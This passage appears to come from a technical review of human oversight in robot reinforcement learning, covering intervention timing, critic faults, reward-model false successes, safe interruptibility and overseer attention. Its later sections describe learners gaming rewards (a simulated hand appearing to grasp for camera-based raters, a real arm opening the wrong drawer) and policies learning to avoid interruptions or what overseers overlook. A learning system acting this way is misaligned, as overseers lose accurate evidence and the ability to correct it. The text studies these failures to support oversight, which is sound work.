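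Each operator marked the same videos inconsistently across viewings, even though they knew how each video ended after the first. Marking a video is different from grabbing the controls, and two operators are a very small sample. But the result makes it hard to treat the overseer's delay $d$, which determines the size of the recoverable set, as a single number. An overseer who usually reacts within half a second but occasionally takes four seconds leaves the robot a much smaller safe region than their average delay suggests. The inconsistency is also a problem for methods that attribute the error to the few steps just before a takeover, since it may have occurred much earlier.

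Experience also affects when people step in. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, had 27 people watch a simulated tracked robot explore tunnels. Participants could help once per tunnel by placing a waypoint for the robot to drive to. Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the others, mostly because the robot had stopped, was close to an obstacle or was retracing its path. Experienced participants gave it more time to recover on its own. One participant with moderate experience described waiting 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was stuck against a wall, because it sometimes got free in that time.

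Stepping in early did not help much. When the researchers ran the simulation onward from each waypoint, robots helped by novices explored no more than a robot left alone, within statistical error, while robots helped by the more experienced groups explored more. Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 on average, about the same as the experienced group's 6.8, while the group in between averaged 4.2. The experienced group had only five members, and eight of the 27 participants gave no complete ratings.

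In the block-placing study, described in full in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025), Wang and colleagues report that people tended to correct the robot earlier when it seemed more competent, and sometimes without need. They had predicted that people would expect a competent robot to succeed until it was too late to correct it. Familiarity with a robot's ability to recover and a general impression of competence may have opposite effects on how soon people step in, and nobody has separated the two in a robot that is really learning.

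### What people do with the controls

A timely takeover helps only if the human acts better than the robot would have. In the data from Teegavarapu and colleagues, the human's action had a higher value than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. The team also estimated how many steps the task would still need after each action, relative to the best action in the same state. This ratio averaged 3.16 for interventions and 1.91 for demonstrations that people gave from the start of the task. In 30.1% of interventions, the arm ended up further from finishing the task than when the intervention began.

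These figures probably somewhat understate how well people did. The scores come from one trained policy, which may undervalue a sensible grasp from a side it never learned to use. A person who lifted the robot's arm out of trouble may also have prevented a problem that the task reward does not count. But these limitations are less likely to explain the gap between interventions and demonstrations, because both were scored the same way. Someone who takes over has to start from the awkward position the robot is already in.

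Expert Intervention Learning and HG-DAgger both assume that human corrections are nearly optimal. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* shows where that assumption is most and least plausible. The researchers took 20 demonstrations of a robot hanging a decorative knot on a hook and measured how much the human's actions varied in similar states. Operators picked up the knot in much the same way every time, but their actions varied widely in states that called for precision. This measures how consistently people steer, not whether they would step in at the same moment.

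The learning method in that paper makes use of the pattern. It fits a distribution to the human actions, with mean $\beta(s)$ and spread $\sigma_\beta(s)$, and keeps the policy's action $\pi(s)$ close to the mean only where people agree:

$$\|\pi(s)-\beta(s)\|\le\kappa\,\sigma_\beta(s),$$

where $\kappa$ sets how strict the limit is. Where the spread is large, the robot is freer to find its own solution by trial and error. On the knot task this method reached a stable 100% success rate after 60 minutes, whereas HG-DAgger, which copies every correction, fell to 40% as more poor ones came in. For safety the pattern is less convenient, since a tight spot next to something fragile is where a rescue most needs a steady hand.

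Takeovers get worse as the robot's body gets more complicated. *ROVE* (2026) describes a humanoid with dexterous hands, which an operator in a VR headset steers with their own body movements. A supervisor pauses the robot when it seems about to fail. The operator then copies its pose as closely as possible and takes over. Even skilled operators typically hesitated at first, pulling the hand back or getting used to the robot's position. *ROVE* calls this the adaptation stage and separates it from the recovery that follows.

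A policy trained with HG-DAgger on all the human actions, including hesitation, did worse than the initial policy on both tasks. The paper's method, which learns which parts of a takeover are worth copying, raised success at wiping a whiteboard from 45% to 80% over three rounds. Treating the adaptation stage as part of the recovery, with everything else unchanged, lowered success from 65% to 50%. That is a difference of only three trials out of 20, so HG-DAgger's poor results on both tasks are the stronger evidence.

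The humanoid's case is easier than many because the robot pauses while the operator gets ready. Pausing doesn't help if the robot is off balance or is carrying something that is already falling.

### Failures without a stall

An overseer who waits for signs that the robot is losing progress will often be too late to stop a fast failure. Suppose the arm carrying a glass at 0.2 metres per second should set it down 20 centimetres from the table's edge but keeps going. After nine steps at ten steps a second, it has travelled 18 centimetres. The remaining 2 centimetres are exactly its braking distance, and the overseer has not yet begun to react. A more violent error would be obvious at once because it would cause a sharp drop in value, but the glass may already have fallen by then.

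People might step in sooner if a real glass were at risk. These studies gave them little reason to hurry, because the robots were simulated or recorded, or handled things like wooden blocks. MILE predicts earlier takeovers when the stakes are higher, but none of the studies tested this by varying the consequences of failure. Many participants were also trained operators who knew they were in an experiment, and supervising a robot for even an hour is easier than doing so for a full shift, because attention declines over time.

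Smooth mistakes are a different problem because the robot shows no sign of difficulty. The block-placing arm moved as smoothly towards a wrong hole as towards the right one. People caught many of these errors, but late, which is soon enough when the task is putting blocks in holes. Wang and colleagues did not analyse cut-offs earlier than 70% of the planned path, because corrections that early made up only 6.5% of their data, and they note that participants often waited until the end of the task.

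In one of the tunnels that Jiang and colleagues used, the robot had no serious trouble until late in the mission, when it reached a junction and chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter one it hadn't. To notice the mistake, participants had to remember where the robot had been and compare two routes, one of which it never took. Only a few recognised the error and corrected it. Many had already used their single intervention on something else, and in this tunnel the robot covered more ground when people left it alone.

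## Faults in the learning that watching does not reveal

Anyone who remembered the route could have seen the robot's mistake when it drove down the wrong tunnel. Faults in the critic, the reward or the stored experience are even harder to notice, because the robot may behave well for some time before they change what it does. During that time, watching the robot more closely won't reveal them, but a few simple measurements often would.

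### Forgetting a danger

A neural network stores everything it has learned in one set of weights, so training it on one situation can change its output in another. Learning systems counter this by mixing old experience into every update. But a robot that has learned to avoid the table's edge stops gathering experience there. Suppose an arm spent 50 steps at the edge early in a session of 32,000 steps, the length of the memory-card run, and the learner draws 128 stored steps at random for each update. By the end, about four updates in five include no steps from the edge. The critic's low estimate for moving towards the edge can then drift upwards while the arm works flawlessly in the middle of the table.

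Saunders and colleagues also encountered forgetting in their Atari experiments. HIL-SERL protects against some of it by frequently replaying human corrections, so the robot keeps training on the rescue. But the robot's own steps towards the edge make up a shrinking share of the stored experience.

A related problem is that fine-tuning can overwrite what a robot already does well. *EvoHIL* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this when adapting robot arms to new lighting. It keeps frozen copies of the critic and policy from before fine-tuning and penalises the new networks for departing from them. Three quarters of the replayed robot experience still comes from the original lighting. However, the penalty applies only to states from demonstrations and human corrections, not to failures, so the method preserves the robot's skills better than what it has learned about dangers.

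An overseer can detect forgetting by storing a few dozen recordings of dangerous moments and having each new critic score them. If the estimated value of moving towards the edge climbs from 0.05 to 0.3 over an hour, the robot is forgetting, even if it hasn't gone near the edge in that hour.

### Overestimating the unfamiliar

A critic learns from actions already taken and has to extrapolate to all others. Some of its estimates will be too high, and training tends to favour those actions because it moves the policy towards actions with high estimated value. Suppose ten untried actions are all worth 0.5, and the critic's errors are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will then be about 0.65 on average. The error also spreads, because the critic uses its estimate for the next step to calculate its estimate for the current one.

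If a robot arm has pushed a USB plug straight into its port hundreds of times but has never tried a steep tilt, its critic may overrate the tilted push. This error has no visible effect until an update moves the policy far enough for the arm to try that push. Online learning corrects such errors because a failed attempt lowers the estimate, but only after the plug has hit the port. An overseer who takes over before contact protects the port but also prevents the failed attempt that would have corrected the critic.

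Wang and Wang (2026), in *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning*, restrict the choice of actions to avoid overestimates. For each stored state, their method compares only the action the current policy proposes with one from the records, and trains the policy to copy whichever the critic rates higher. The critic learns from the rewards that followed each recorded action, without relying on its own estimate for the next step. On a real USB insertion task, the robot reached 99% success in 30 minutes, whereas HIL-SERL took about five hours to reach 100%. It is unclear how much of the speed comes from avoiding overestimates, and Wang and Wang plan further experiments to separate the effects of the two changes. Faster training also leaves the overseer less time to find any remaining faults.

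Supervisors can check the critic by comparing its predictions with actual outcomes. With a single reward of 1 at the end and a discount factor of 0.97, a state 30 steps before success should have a value of about 0.40, and a state that leads to failure should have a value of zero. If the critic's predictions average 0.6 over many unaided attempts and the outcomes average 0.35, the critic is too optimistic. The comparison must exclude attempts that a person rescued, because those outcomes are weak evidence of what the policy would have achieved alone.

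### Rewarding a false success

HIL-SERL's reward classifier was right 97% of the time on the memory-card task, but it judges an image at every step. Even a classifier that wrongly accepts only one failure image in a thousand would reward nearly 10% of failed 100-step attempts, if its errors were independent. Zhang and colleagues reduce such isolated errors by requiring several positive images in a row. That doesn't help when a wrong position looks like success from the camera's angle, because the policy can hold that position. Training then makes the position more common because the classifier rewards it.

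A person can make the same error as a classifier. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment that used human judgements to train a simulated robot hand to grasp objects. People watched pairs of short video clips, all showing the scene from one viewpoint, and chose the clip that came closer to the goal. The learning system inferred a reward from their choices. The hand learned to move in front of the object as seen from the camera, which looked like a grasp in the clips even though the hand wasn't holding anything. The original team fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

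Some early movements happened to look like grasps, people preferred them, and training produced more of them. This could happen without the robot having any idea of deceiving anyone. The case matters for supervision because the error came from the judgments people made while watching. An overseer with the same view during operation would also have thought the robot was learning to grasp.

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026; not the HIL-SERL team) documents a false success on a physical robot. The task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The reward came from Robometer, a general-purpose model that estimates the probability of success from eight images of an attempt. The team trained policies in simulation and then ran them on a real Franka arm without further training.

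| Policy on the real arm | Opened the middle drawer | Failed by opening the upper drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Trained on Robometer's reward | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true task completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Each row covers 120 trials. The two trained policies differed by 14.2 percentage points in wrong-drawer failures, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 25. Success rose under both rewards, so someone following only the success rate would have thought training with Robometer was going well.

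The explanation in *CriticHack* starts from a standard result about training that keeps a policy close to its starting point. If $p_0(\tau)$ is the initial probability of an attempt $\tau$ and $r(\tau)$ its reward, the best policy under this constraint has

$$p^*(\tau)\propto p_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta},$$

where a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further. Suppose, with invented rewards, that 17% of attempts succeed and score 0.8, 14% open the wrong drawer and score 0.7, and the other 69% achieve little and score 0.2. With $\beta=0.5$, success rises to about 35% and wrong-drawer failures to 23%. Both grow at the expense of the low-scoring attempts, even though the reward model correctly ranks success highest.

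The usual accuracy check misses this because most failures are easy to recognise. Given a random success and a random failure, Robometer scored the success higher 85% of the time in simulation. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, barely better than chance. The team therefore recommends checking, before training, which kinds of failure score well above the attempts they could replace. In a block-stacking task, this check correctly predicted which of three arrangements would cause trouble. In that arrangement, wrong-block stacks rose from 20% to 69%.

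A person watching the cabinet would have seen the wrong drawer open, so this fault is much easier to catch than the grasping illusion. But it is becoming common to leave the judgement to a model, and people who do so and look only at graphs will miss the fault. In *RoboReward* (2026), the robotics model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave a real robot full marks for placing a toy monkey on a towel while the robot was still holding the toy above it. *Robometer* (2026) reports that another reward model, also called RoboReward, produced 45 false successes and only 6 true ones during a reinforcement-learning run, often because the robot was handling the wrong object. The Robometer model produced no false successes there but failed on the drawers, so reliability on one task evidently doesn't carry over to another.

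A classifier that has passed its tests can also become unreliable when conditions change. On the six real-robot tasks in *EvoHIL*, a fixed classifier agreed poorly with human confirmations of success after the lighting changed. *EvoHIL* retrains the classifier during operation, using only human-confirmed images as positive examples, because training on the classifier's own positive predictions could reinforce its mistakes.

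*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general text on these methods, advises engineers to log real task metrics separately from the training reward. For the memory card, somebody could switch the computer on and see whether it detects the memory. Engineers can then watch for a reward that keeps rising while this independent measure doesn't. Counting each kind of failure separately also helps, because in the drawer experiment success and one kind of failure rose together.

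### Evidence that goes out of date

Even when the critic and the reward are sound, an update may make the overseer's observations out of date, because they were of an earlier version of the policy. An overseer could log which version made each attempt and measure how much each new version's actions differ from the previous version's on a fixed set of recorded states. A large difference is a reason to watch more closely, but a small one is less reassuring than it seems, because the policies that learned to open the wrong drawer had changed about as much from their starting point as the policies that hadn't.

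How much watching would be enough if the policy stayed the same? If it fails with probability $p$ per episode and episodes are independent, the chance of seeing $n$ episodes without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $p$, one needs this chance to be at most 5%:

$$(1-p)^n\le 0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

By the **rule of three**, showing that failures are rarer than 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean episodes, or 25 hours at 30 seconds each. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4,700 episodes. An episode that a person rescued doesn't count as clean. The calculation also assumes that the observer recognises every failure, but the people judging the grasping hand missed some.

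A supervisor sees too few episodes during training to rule out rare failures. Most HIL-SERL tasks trained in 1 to 2.5 hours, and 2.5 hours has room for 300 episodes of 30 seconds. Even if the robot completed all 300 without a failure and the policy never changed, they would show only that failures were rarer than about 1 in 100. The memory-card policy succeeded in all 100 test trials after training had ended, which is compatible with a failure rate of almost 3%. During training, there is even less evidence about any one version of a policy. Gu and colleagues release a new version after every five successful episodes, and five episodes without a failure can rule out only failure rates above 45%.

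This is somewhat too pessimistic, because consecutive versions are usually similar and an observer can reasonably carry some confidence over from one to the next. How much depends on how quickly the failure rate can change between versions, which the observer can't determine from the episodes alone. A policy can improve on average while becoming worse in a rare situation. An observer who has seen nothing go wrong for two hours therefore has good evidence against frequent failures but very little against rare ones, which may include the broken glass.

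### When the intervention is the lesson

Interventions sometimes obscure the evidence, but they also change what the robot learns, and some methods rely on this. *RLIF* uses no task reward. The robot receives −1 on the step just before a person intervenes and 0 on every other step, so training optimises for as few interruptions as possible. This is useful because people can often recognise a mistake that they cannot correct well.

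In simulation, RLIF worked well even with poor teachers. An expert that could make a two-legged walker achieve only about 20% of the reference score still trained it to 103%, because the expert judged the walker's actions by a higher standard than it could meet itself. HG-DAgger reached 12% with the same expert. When the interventions came at random moments, RLIF reached only 19%, so most of the information came from their timing. With a person supervising a real arm, RLIF took 20 minutes, including resets and pauses, to learn to fit a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres in 100% of trials. It also learned to unfold a cloth in 95% of trials.

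The method inherits the overseer's tolerance for error. In its theoretical analysis, the learned policy falls short of the best possible one by at most

$$\min\{V^*-V^{\text{ref}},\;V^*-V^{\text{exp}}\}+\frac{\delta\epsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

$V^*$ is the value of the best policy, $V^{\text{exp}}$ is the value of the expert's own steering, and $V^{\text{ref}}$ is the value of the policy the expert uses as a standard for judging. $\delta$ is how much worse an action must be than the expert's own before the expert objects, and $\epsilon$ measures how often the learned policy disagrees with the expert or the reference. At a discount factor of 0.99, the last term is $100\,\delta\epsilon$, so a small tolerance can add up. The guarantee also assumes that the expert usually objects when the gap exceeds $\delta$, so it doesn't cover faults the expert can't see.

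When Teegavarapu and colleagues had four people supervise training on two simulated tasks, RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 to 12,000 steps allowed. HIL-SERL's method also failed, so the small number of steps was part of the reason. People also tend to take over after a setback, so the −1 penalty often falls on a step where the robot did nothing wrong. The critic passes part of the penalty back to earlier steps, including the one at fault, but it needs many examples to identify that step.

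### Learning as if nobody had intervened

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) try to remove the effect of interventions on learning. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than sorting does, so the robot has a reason to stay indoors even though nobody wanted to discourage the trips.

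In their framework, an interruption temporarily replaces the robot's policy with another, such as "stop moving". A learner is **safely interruptible** if, despite repeated interruptions, it ends up choosing actions as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. Whether it does so can depend on one term in the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two classic algorithms, both move the estimated value of an action towards a target:

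$$\text{Q-learning: } r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r+\gamma\,Q(s',a').$$

Q-learning updates its value estimates using the action with the highest estimated value in the next state, whatever the robot did there. Sarsa uses the action the robot took, even if a person forced it, so it learns the value of acting under interruption.

Orseau and Armstrong show the difference between Sarsa and Q-learning with a two-state example. In the first state, the robot can stay put for a reward of 0.9 or earn 1 by moving to the second state. There it can earn another 1, unless an interruption forces an action worth 0. With a discount factor of 0.5 and no interruptions, always staying is worth 1.8 and moving is worth 2. If interruptions hit at least half of the visits to the second state, moving is worth less than 1.75. Sarsa learns this lower value and keeps the robot in the first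 state, where nobody interrupts it. Q-learning still learns a value of 2. Safe Sarsa corrects the fault with a small change: after an interruption, the update uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy instead of the forced one.

The proofs assume conditions that real robots don't meet. The number of states must be finite, the robot must keep trying every action in every state, and it must be able to get from any state to any other. A robot that can break a glass fails the last condition, because it can't return to a state in which the glass is whole. The probability of interruption must also start below 1 and may approach 1 only gradually, because a robot that people always stop at the same place never learns what lies beyond it. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that search directly for a policy can be made safe in the same way. HIL-SERL's critic is closer to Safe Sarsa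 than to plain Sarsa, because its target uses an action drawn from the current policy. This similarity is encouraging, but the proofs don't extend to neural networks trained on camera images.

The kind of intervention also matters. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) notes that the result for Q-learning applies when people override the robot's action, not when they hold the robot in the same state. Ending an attempt early causes a similar problem because the robot receives less reward, as *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out. If the software records an emergency stop as the end of the attempt, an arm close to success loses the reward it was about to earn. Even Q-learning would learn from that loss, because the records show nothing after the stop. The software can instead mark the attempt as unfinished and let the critic estimate the reward that would have followed.

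Orseau and Armstrong's safe interruptibility also assumes that the designer has already written a correct reward, so the robot loses nothing by ignoring the interruptions. In the memory-card task, the reward has no extra penalty for cracking the motherboard. If a person prevents the crack and the learner ignores the intervention, the robot learns nothing about the danger. RLIF makes the opposite assumption, that the person's objections are the only reward worth using. Most real tasks fall between the two, with a reward that covers the goal but leaves out much of the possible damage.

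### Rewarding help without rewarding trouble

*AI Safety Gridworlds* asks for robots that neither avoid interruptions nor seek them. A robot could learn to seek them under Q-OIL, the learning method that Teegavarapu and colleagues developed after studying human takeovers. Q-OIL adds a bonus to each step on which a person is in control, to encourage the robot to explore in the direction of the correction. With a single critic, the bonus would also raise the value of the actions that led to the takeover. Suppose a takeover lasts five steps, the bonus is 0.5 per step and the discount factor is 0.99. A critic that follows the recorded steps would then value the robot's last action before the takeover at about 2.4, while completing the task earns 1, so the robot would be rewarded more for getting into trouble than for succeeding.

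Q-OIL prevents this by using two critics. The task critic learns only from the task reward, in the normal way. The optimistic critic, which guides the policy, has the target

$$r^{\text{task}}+r^{\text{bonus}}+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a').$$

The bonus applies only to the step where the person acted. The task critic, which is trained without the bonus, supplies the value of everything after that step, so the bonus does not propagate back to the states that led the person to intervene. As interventions become rarer, the two critics converge.

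The team illustrated the leak on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. With one critic, high values spread to every square the simulated robot had visited, and the robot got stuck before reaching the goal. With two critics, the values rose steadily towards the goal. In simulated manipulation tasks, performance with two critics was stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the single-critic version failed at the high end of that range. The separation isn't perfect, because neural networks give similar values to similar inputs, and the moment before a takeover can look almost the same as the moment after it.

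### Avoiding the fault or avoiding the stop

A robot might learn to avoid being stopped instead of avoiding the fault. The extreme case, a robot that disables its stop button, hardly applies to the arms described so far. The memory-card policy can only move the gripper, so it has no way to prevent an intervention.

A subtler version of this problem can arise without a button and without the robot having any concept of a person. If interventions carry a penalty, training favours any change that makes them rarer, whether it removes a fault or makes the overseer miss it. Because people tend to react to setbacks, a penalty would discourage visible trouble, such as fumbling near the table's edge, more reliably than a smooth movement that ends in the wrong place. The same can happen without an explicit penalty if the robot loses the reward for attempts that are stopped.

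The mechanism is sound, and the grasping hand shows that training can exploit the limits of human perception. But that hand was simulated, and human judgement was its only reward. Real arms learned two tasks from RLIF's penalty, and anyone could check the outcomes, so what they learned was evidently mostly the task. The risk is probably greatest when the outcome is hard to see, the overseer always has the same view, and interventions are the main source of reward.

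A falling intervention rate can't show whether a robot has improved or has only learned what its overseer overlooks. A second person can check by reviewing a random sample of uninterrupted attempts from another camera angle. If the reviewer also finds fewer faults than before, the robot has improved. If the reviewer finds as many or more, the robot has learned what the overseer overlooks. The policy should never train on the reviewer's verdicts, or it will eventually learn what the reviewer overlooks too.

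### Freezing, testing and rolling back

The most direct remedy is to stop the policy from changing while people gather evidence about it. The robot can run a frozen **checkpoint**, a copy of the networks saved at one moment, while the learner continues in the background. Every clean episode then counts towards the same total. The test still requires 25 hours of robot operation, but ten identical robots could complete it in two and a half hours if they face the same range of situations.

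Freezing the policy during supervision may do less harm than one would expect. Gu and colleagues compared their system with a version that kept the policy fixed while people supervised it and did all the training afterwards. After the same number of updates, the two performed comparably on four real two-armed tasks, with 20 test runs per task. The people supervising the fixed version watched an unchanging robot throughout, but they gave up improvement during the session, which matters if the robot is already doing useful work.

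Before a new checkpoint replaces the old one, a team can give it a **held-out test** of situations that the learner never trains on. *EvoHIL* does this for its reward classifier, which must exceed a set accuracy on separate images, with successes and failures weighted equally, before it goes into use. A policy's test should include the recorded dangers and each known kind of false success, since an overall score can hide both. Testing more checkpoints makes it more likely that a faulty one will pass by chance. A checkpoint that fails on average once in 1,000 episodes has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 without a failure. A team that tests 20 such checkpoints and releases the first to pass has a 64% chance of releasing one of them.

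If a fault appears after release, the team can **roll back** to an earlier checkpoint. Restoring only the policy isn't enough if the cause lies in the critic, classifier or stored experience, because further training will reproduce the fault. *EvoHIL* doesn't update stored rewards when its classifier improves, so old false successes remain in the training data. A thorough rollback restores the critic and classifier along with the policy, and removes or relabels the suspect experience. The team can identify that experience only if it logged which version of the classifier rewarded each attempt.

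## The time available and the time people take

Freezing or rolling back a policy can take minutes, but a rescue has to happen in the few seconds before the harm. If a robot arm is 0.3 metres from an obstacle and heading straight for it, the overseer has to notice, decide to step in and move a hand. The command then has to reach the robot, and the arm has to stop before it touches the obstacle.

### The timing condition

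If nobody intervenes, an arm moving at speed $v$ covers the distance $D$ to the obstacle in $D/v$ seconds. Stopping takes up some of that time. An arm that brakes at a rate $a$ needs $v/a$ seconds to stop and travels half as far in those seconds as it would at full speed, so braking uses up $v/2a$ of the time to contact. What remains is the **time budget**, the time between the first sign of trouble and the point of no return. An intervention is in time if

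$$t_{\text{notice}}+t_{\text{decide}}+t_{\text{act}}+t_{\text{send}}\ \le\ \frac{D}{v}-\frac{v}{2a}.$$

The left-hand side is the overseer's delay $d$, split into its parts. The condition is the same as for the car and the wall, with both sides divided by the speed. The table applies it to an arm that can brake at 1 metre per second squared and is 0.3 metres from the obstacle when it shows the first sign of trouble.

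| Speed | Time to contact | Used up by braking | Time budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.6 s | 0.25 s | 0.35 s |
| 0.25 m/s | 1.2 s | 0.125 s | 1.075 s |
| 0.1 m/s | 3 s | 0.05 s | 2.95 s |

Halving the speed from 0.5 to 0.25 metres per second triples the time budget, because the arm takes longer to arrive and stops more quickly.

People need about a quarter of a second to press a button when a light they are waiting for comes on. If the arm is moving at 0.5 metres per second, that leaves a tenth of a second for everything else. If the arm takes a new action ten times a second, a command that just misses one control step has to wait for the next, which may use up the remaining time. The overseer would have to react immediately, with no time to work out whether the arm was going to turn away by itself. A remote overseer has even less time, because the picture and the command both have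 to cross a network.

### How long a takeover takes

The best measurements of human takeovers come from automated driving. In a typical experiment, a person sits in a simulated car that drives itself. The car beeps or displays a request to take over, and the researchers time how long the driver takes to brake, steer or press a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) covers 129 studies with 520 mean or median takeover times, each for a different experimental condition. These ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a systematic review of 100 articles, gives the average as 2.72 seconds.

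The 19.79 seconds came from an experiment in which the request counted down from 60, so the drivers had no reason to hurry. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Ayoub, Du and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed the data and excluded this value as an outlier. None of the other 519 values exceeds 8.7 seconds. One of the shortest averages, 0.87 seconds, came from drivers who had to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign.

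A takeover of 2.72 seconds would just about save the arm moving at 0.1 metres per second but would be far too late at the other two speeds. Planning around an average would be unwise, however, because takeover times are skewed: most people respond fairly quickly and a few take much longer. In 14 studies that reported both figures, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was about 1.12 times the median. If takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, a common model for skewed reaction times, that ratio and a mean of 2.72 seconds imply that one takeover in 20 lasts longer than 5.3 seconds and one in 100 longer than 7.4. This calculation is rough because it treats many different experiments as one. In *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) also caution that individual drivers in the meta-analysis could have been much slower than the averages, and that collisions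 are outliers in the distribution.

Takeover times may be shorter in real cars than in simulators. Liang and colleagues cite records of 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers, with an average time of 1.14 seconds. The averages for individual manufacturers ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, so the overall average depends a lot on which manufacturer's cars supplied most of the data.

### What makes people slower

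Zhang and colleagues looked for causes in three ways. They compared conditions within the same study, then compared across studies, and then combined both comparisons in one statistical model. All three analyses agreed that drivers took longer

- with a handheld device,
- while doing something else that needed their eyes,
- without an earlier takeover in the same experiment,
- when the situation was less urgent,
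- when the request was only visual, or when there was no request, compared with one they could hear or feel.

Age had no consistent effect. Conditions with a longer average response time also had a wider spread, so a distraction that slows the average driver probably slows the slowest drivers even more.

Takeover time varies with urgency. Earlier meta-analyses that Ayoub and colleagues cite found that people take 0.2 to 0.3 seconds longer to take over for every extra second of warning. If overseers behave like drivers, slowing a robot down to give its overseer one more second should therefore leave only 0.7 to 0.8 seconds of extra time after the takeover. Complicated surroundings also make people slower. In an experiment from the review by Liang and colleagues, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic, presumably because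 they had more to check before choosing where to steer.

These numbers may not carry over well to someone watching a learning robot. Most of the drivers received a warning that something was wrong and they should act immediately, but the overseer of a learning robot often gets no warning. Even the unwarned drivers in the meta-analysis responded to a definite event on the road, and the researchers measured their response times from that event. There is no such event when a robot's arm slowly drifts off course. When operators watched the same recorded failure several times, the moments they chose to step in sometimes differed by more than three seconds, which is longer than the average driver's entire takeover.

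However, many of the drivers were reading, talking or watching videos with their hands off the wheel. The operator in a HIL-SERL session is supposed to be watching the arm, with the controller within reach. An attentive overseer can probably respond to an obvious fault faster than the drivers did on average, but may be much slower than they were when the fault is subtle.

### A first input is not yet a correction

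Researchers usually measure response time up to the moment the driver has turned the steering wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal 10% of the way down. Some measure only until the driver's hands return to the wheel. Liang and colleagues prefer the later point because returning the hands to the wheel is closer to a reflex and takes about the same time in most situations. At either point, the driver may still do the wrong thing. Drivers with very little time respond quickly but tend to overreact, for example by braking or steering too hard.

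The review therefore adds a **takeover buffer**, the time left after the driver's first input. Experimenters have recommended time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds for drivers. These budgets run until the car would hit something or reach the limit of what it can handle, so they include braking time. Liang and colleagues subtracted the measured takeover times from the time budgets and found an average buffer of 6.00 seconds, against an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. On average, then, the first input comes less than a third of the way through the time that experimenters consider sufficient. More warning helps only up to a point, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

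*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) studied the buffer directly in a simulator experiment with 57 drivers. The car drove at 100 kilometres per hour and asked the driver to take over 7 seconds before it would reach a crash in its lane, and the driver then had to change lanes. Buffers of about 5 to 6 seconds gave the best results for both safety and comfort. However, everybody had the same 7 seconds, so the drivers with those buffers were the ones who had responded within 1 to 2 seconds, and quick drivers may just be better at avoiding crashes. An earlier experiment described in the paper did vary the buffer, using 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds. All the takeovers succeeded, and drivers liked 4 seconds best.

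An overseer who only has to press a stop button doesn't need such a buffer, because they have nothing left to do after pressing it. The hesitation of the humanoid's operators in *ROVE* suggests that steering by hand is closer to the drivers' situation. An overseer short of time should therefore stop the robot first, if it can stop safely, and then work out the correction.

### Attention over a long session

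Participants in takeover experiments expect something to happen, and it usually does soon, but overseers may have to wait much longer. During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators on long patrols missed submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this question in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). For two hours, people watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps, one per second. Twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, the pointer jumped two steps, and the watcher had to press a key. People missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26% in the second, with slightly more misses after that. Detection did not decline like this among people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest.

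Most HIL-SERL training sessions last about as long as Mackworth's. Watching an arm learn is more interesting than watching a pointer. The operator also intervenes often early in training, but later the robot rarely needs help and the job becomes more like watching the pointer.

Faults are harder to spot when they are rare, even for people who are not tired. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, had people look for a tool in pictures of cluttered objects. They missed it 7% of the time when half the pictures contained one, and 30% of the time when one picture in 100 did. If the same is true of overseers, they will miss a larger share of a robot's failures as it fails less often. The total number of unnoticed failures would still fall, because going from one failure in two attempts to one in 100 cuts failures by a factor of 50, while the miss rate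 rises by a factor of about four.

Trust in the machine also matters. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, gave people three flight tasks in a simulator. They did two by hand, while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and sometimes missed a fault. When the system's reliability stayed constant, people caught about 33% of the faults it missed. When it alternated between high and low reliability, they caught about 82%. People who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all of them. Having other tasks to do therefore seems to cause much of the failure to notice faults, which is a reason not to let an overseer answer messages or prepare the next experiment while the robot is running. Changes in a learning robot's reliability might keep people alert, but its reliability tends to settle at a high level towards the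 end of training.

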